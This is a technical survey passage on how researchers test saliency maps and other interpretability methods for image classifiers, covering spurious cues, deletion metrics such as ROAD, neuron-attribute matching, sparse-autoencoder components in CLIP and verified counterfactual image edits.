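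A saliency map can pass the weight test by changing with the weights and still fail to reveal a spurious feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on artificial cues, then tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested, including saliency maps, did poorly, especially with cues that don't look like a distinct thing, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes wrongly suggested that a network relied on a cue.

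### When the cue is missing from the picture

A saliency map can only mark what is in the picture, but a network can also make a mistake because something is missing. Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs that contained sheep. The network learned to use the square, so it often labelled sheep as cows in the test photographs, which had no square.

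Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified photographs. This map would score well against an object mask. But the network failed because the square was missing, and a map of the test photograph could not mark something absent from it. The same applies to the missing snow around the polar bear on grass.

Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training photographs instead. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, they computed

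$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z')\big)$$

where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. A positive score means that a small training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on $z'$. They then computed how much each pixel of the training photograph affected this score and drew the result as a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training photographs showed sheep with the red square, and the heat maps highlighted the square.

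They also tested these maps on small CIFAR-10 photographs. They kept the 20% of an influential training picture's pixels with the highest map values, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and took one training step on the result. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps therefore contain information about which training pixels matter, although the sheep experiment used a cue the researchers had planted and knew to look for.

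### Fine-tuning networks to change their maps

Changing a network's maps gives better evidence that they can reflect what the network uses. In 2022, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf fine-tuned transformers so that their maps fell more on the object, then tested whether the networks handled unusual pictures better (*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*). Their maps combine gradients with attention weights, so the results don't directly validate Grad-CAM.

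For a picture with map $R$ and object mask $m$, the loss has three parts:

$$L = 0.8\,\big[\,2\,\mathrm{MSE}(R \odot (1-m),\, 0) + 0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}(R \odot m,\, 1)\,\big] + 0.2\,L_{\mathrm{class}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. The first part pushes the map towards 0 on the background, and the second pushes it towards 1 on the object. $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ rewards the network for being more confident in the label it already predicts, which helps to preserve its accuracy. The fine-tuning used only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Averaged over seven transformers, accuracy changed as follows:

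| Test set | Change with human-made masks | Change with automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | −0.8 points | −0.5 points |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

Moving the saliency maps onto the object helped, which suggests that the maps are related to what the networks used. The smaller gains on art and sketches are consistent with this, since these pictures often have little or no background. In one ViT, removing the background part of the loss reduced the gain on ImageNet-A from 8.1 points to 3.1, while removing the object part left it unchanged.

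The results don't prove that all of the improvement came from using the background less. ObjectNet also shows objects in unusual poses, and fine-tuning improved accuracy on artificial pictures of rotated objects. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same networks with masks from other pictures. If that helped just as much, the position of the map would not explain the improvement.

The experiments also show that better alignment doesn't guarantee a better network. Without $L_{\mathrm{class}}$, the same ViT's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 81.5% to 77.8%, although a DeiT's did not fall. The effect of fine-tuning also varied considerably between classes, which Chefer and colleagues think is partly because some objects are hard to recognize without context.

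### Deletion tests and synthetic pictures

Researchers can test a map without an object mask by deleting the pixels it marks as important. If the map is right, the class score should fall quickly. Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a meaningless map can easily score well on some versions of this test. One version, Average Drop, measures how much confidence the network loses when the picture is multiplied by the map. They made a map with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two. Multiplying by this map only dims the picture, so the network can still recognize the object, and the map scored about as well as real ones.

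Another measure, ROAD, gave the meaningless map a low score. It removes a share $k$ of the pixels in two ways, starting with either the least or the most important, and fills the gaps by blending in the surroundings. The score is the average difference in the class probability $f$:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[f(\text{least important removed}) - f(\text{most important removed})\big]$$

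Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. If the probability is 0.9 after removing the least important 20% and 0.3 after removing the most important 20%, that share contributes the difference, 0.6. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so a sharply focused map and a diffuse one with the same ranking get the same score. Like the noise and grey-patch tests, it also gives the network pictures unlike those it was trained on.

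To find out which measures to trust, the researchers made pictures with a known correct map. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help predict the label. The networks still reached about 99% accuracy on new pictures, so the correct map should lie on the shape. Average Drop agreed least with these known maps, and a new measure that combines ROAD with measures of a map's stability and compactness agreed most.

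This design solves the ground-truth problem by ensuring that the network does not rely on the background. It can show that a map wrongly marks an irrelevant background, but not whether the map would mark a background the network did use. Testing that would require pictures with a planted background cue and a separate check that the network had learned it.

Redundant cues make saliency maps hard to interpret even when the ground truth is known. If either of two inputs is enough for a label, equal saliency values for both could mean that the network needs both or only one. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied such cases with artificial data built from logical rules such as "and" and "or". In their earlier work on these data, every saliency method they analysed sometimes missed necessary information. The data were not photographs, but photographs also contain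 many redundant cues, such as a plane's wings and tail.

### Matching neurons to attributes

A map of the whole network's decision can mark a dog's head without showing whether the ears, the eyes or the fur mattered. Moayeri and colleagues therefore used RIVAL10's attribute masks to test whether single neurons correspond to particular attributes. They examined the final features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a layer with 2,048 neurons. For dogs and floppy ears, the procedure was as follows:

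1. For each neuron, find the ten training pictures of dogs that activate it most.
2. Use Grad-CAM to map where the neuron responds in each picture, and keep the area above half of the map's maximum.
3. Compute the IoU between this area and the mask of the floppy ears, and average it over the ten pictures.
4. Choose the neuron with the highest average.

Picking the best of 2,048 neurons on ten pictures will produce some good matches by luck, so the researchers checked the chosen neuron on all test pictures of dogs with floppy ears. Its average IoU was still above 0.5. A neuron chosen for car wheels also continued to match well, so the matches were not due to luck, at least for these two pairs.

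It is less clear that the neuron detects floppy ears as such. RIVAL10's dogs are all Labradors and golden retrievers, so a neuron that responds to the side of a retriever's head would also fit the ear masks well. All the test pictures contained the attribute, so they couldn't show whether the neuron also activates when the attribute is absent.

When Moayeri and colleagues repeated the analysis with all ten classes together, it failed this kind of check. The maps still looked reasonable on the pictures that activated the neurons most, but the neurons' activations did not separate test pictures with an attribute from those without it. For example, a neuron whose map highlighted wheels could be just as active in pictures without wheels.

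Maps hide this problem because each one is rescaled to a maximum of 1. Even a weak response produces a bright spot, and the map doesn't show how weak the response was.

This matters for Salient ImageNet because its masks come from the same kind of neuron responses, although judging each neuron separately for each class avoids the worst of the problem. Within a class, the RIVAL10 results are fairly reassuring, because for both floppy ears and wheels, how strongly a neuron responded had little to do with how well its map fitted the attribute. The fit therefore didn't depend on using only the strongest responses. But the results are evidence against using a neuron that workers called "wheels" in one class to find wheels in other classes. A good match also doesn't show that the network's decision depends on the neuron.

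### Components inside CLIP

Single neurons in transformers often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. *From What to How* describes a way to split CLIP's final features into simpler components with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild each list of features $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i + b$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction that represents one component, $a_i$ is how active that component is in the picture, and $b$ is a constant. The dictionary has 30,000 components, of which at most 64 are active in any picture. To name a component, the method finds the ImageNet category name that best fits the pictures that activate it most.

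A name doesn't show whether CLIP uses the component for a particular answer. The study therefore estimates how much the similarity $y$ between the picture and a caption would fall if the component were absent:

$$R_i \approx a_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

Setting components to 0 in order of this estimate lowered the similarity faster than using a common alternative ranking that ignores how active a component is in the picture, so the estimate better reflects which components CLIP uses. Most components were hard to interpret, though strongly active ones tended to be clearer.

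The study found more than 220 failure cases by looking for components that contributed much more to a class in pictures of other things than they normally do in pictures of that class. These failures came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the picture, and spurious visual cues. CLIP handled spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, but it handled ambiguous words and writing worse.

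The most convincing case combines this analysis with a change to the pictures. A linear classifier for melanoma, trained on the features of a medical version of CLIP, used components for red and pink colouring as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other skin lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier with random variation added along the red component, and its accuracy on melanomas fell by about 5 percentage points in redder pictures, compared with 21 for the original. This shortcut would be hard to see in a saliency map, because an overall red tint has no single location.

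### Counterfactual images

Naming a component after the pictures that activate it most can mislead, because those pictures also have other things in common. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) test components by generating counterfactual images, which are edited versions of a picture meant to change the classifier's answer. They were partly responding to user studies in which saliency maps were no more helpful than similar training examples for judging a model's decisions.

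Their method works with an existing dictionary of components and an image generator that can turn CLIP's features back into a picture:

1. It approximates the classifier with a simple linear rule over the components and keeps the components that the rule uses.
2. In each picture, it moves one component to the highest or lowest value found in real pictures.
3. If the linear rule predicts a different label, it generates the edited picture.
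4. It gives this picture to the real classifier to see whether the label changes.
5. It converts the picture back into features to check that the intended component moved in the right direction.

Only edits that pass the last two checks count as verified. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using pictures they had selected so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". The linear rule predicted 444 label changes for the water-jet component and 309 for one automatically named "hertfordshire". Of these, 92 and 4 respectively passed verification. Ranking the components by the linear rule alone would have greatly exaggerated the importance of "hertfordshire".

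The method also found a cue that nobody had planted. In a classifier for freight cars and passenger cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a component for rail tracks had 40 verified changes. A graffiti component ranked just behind it, matching a spurious feature of freight cars that *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already reported. The most active component in these photographs was instead one for trains, which does not show how the classifier tells the two kinds of car apart.

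The edited pictures showed that the component stood for a central view down a receding track, so "tracks" was also an imprecise name. Raising the component often removed the train car completely, and the classifier then labelled the empty track "freight car". The scene can therefore trigger the label without the object, but this doesn't isolate the effect of tracks when a car is visible. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that many of these edits rebuild the whole scene.

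Fine-tuning the classifier on edited pictures with their original labels raised its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and presence of tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. The original classifier left little room for a larger gain, since it had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars in test photographs with tracks.
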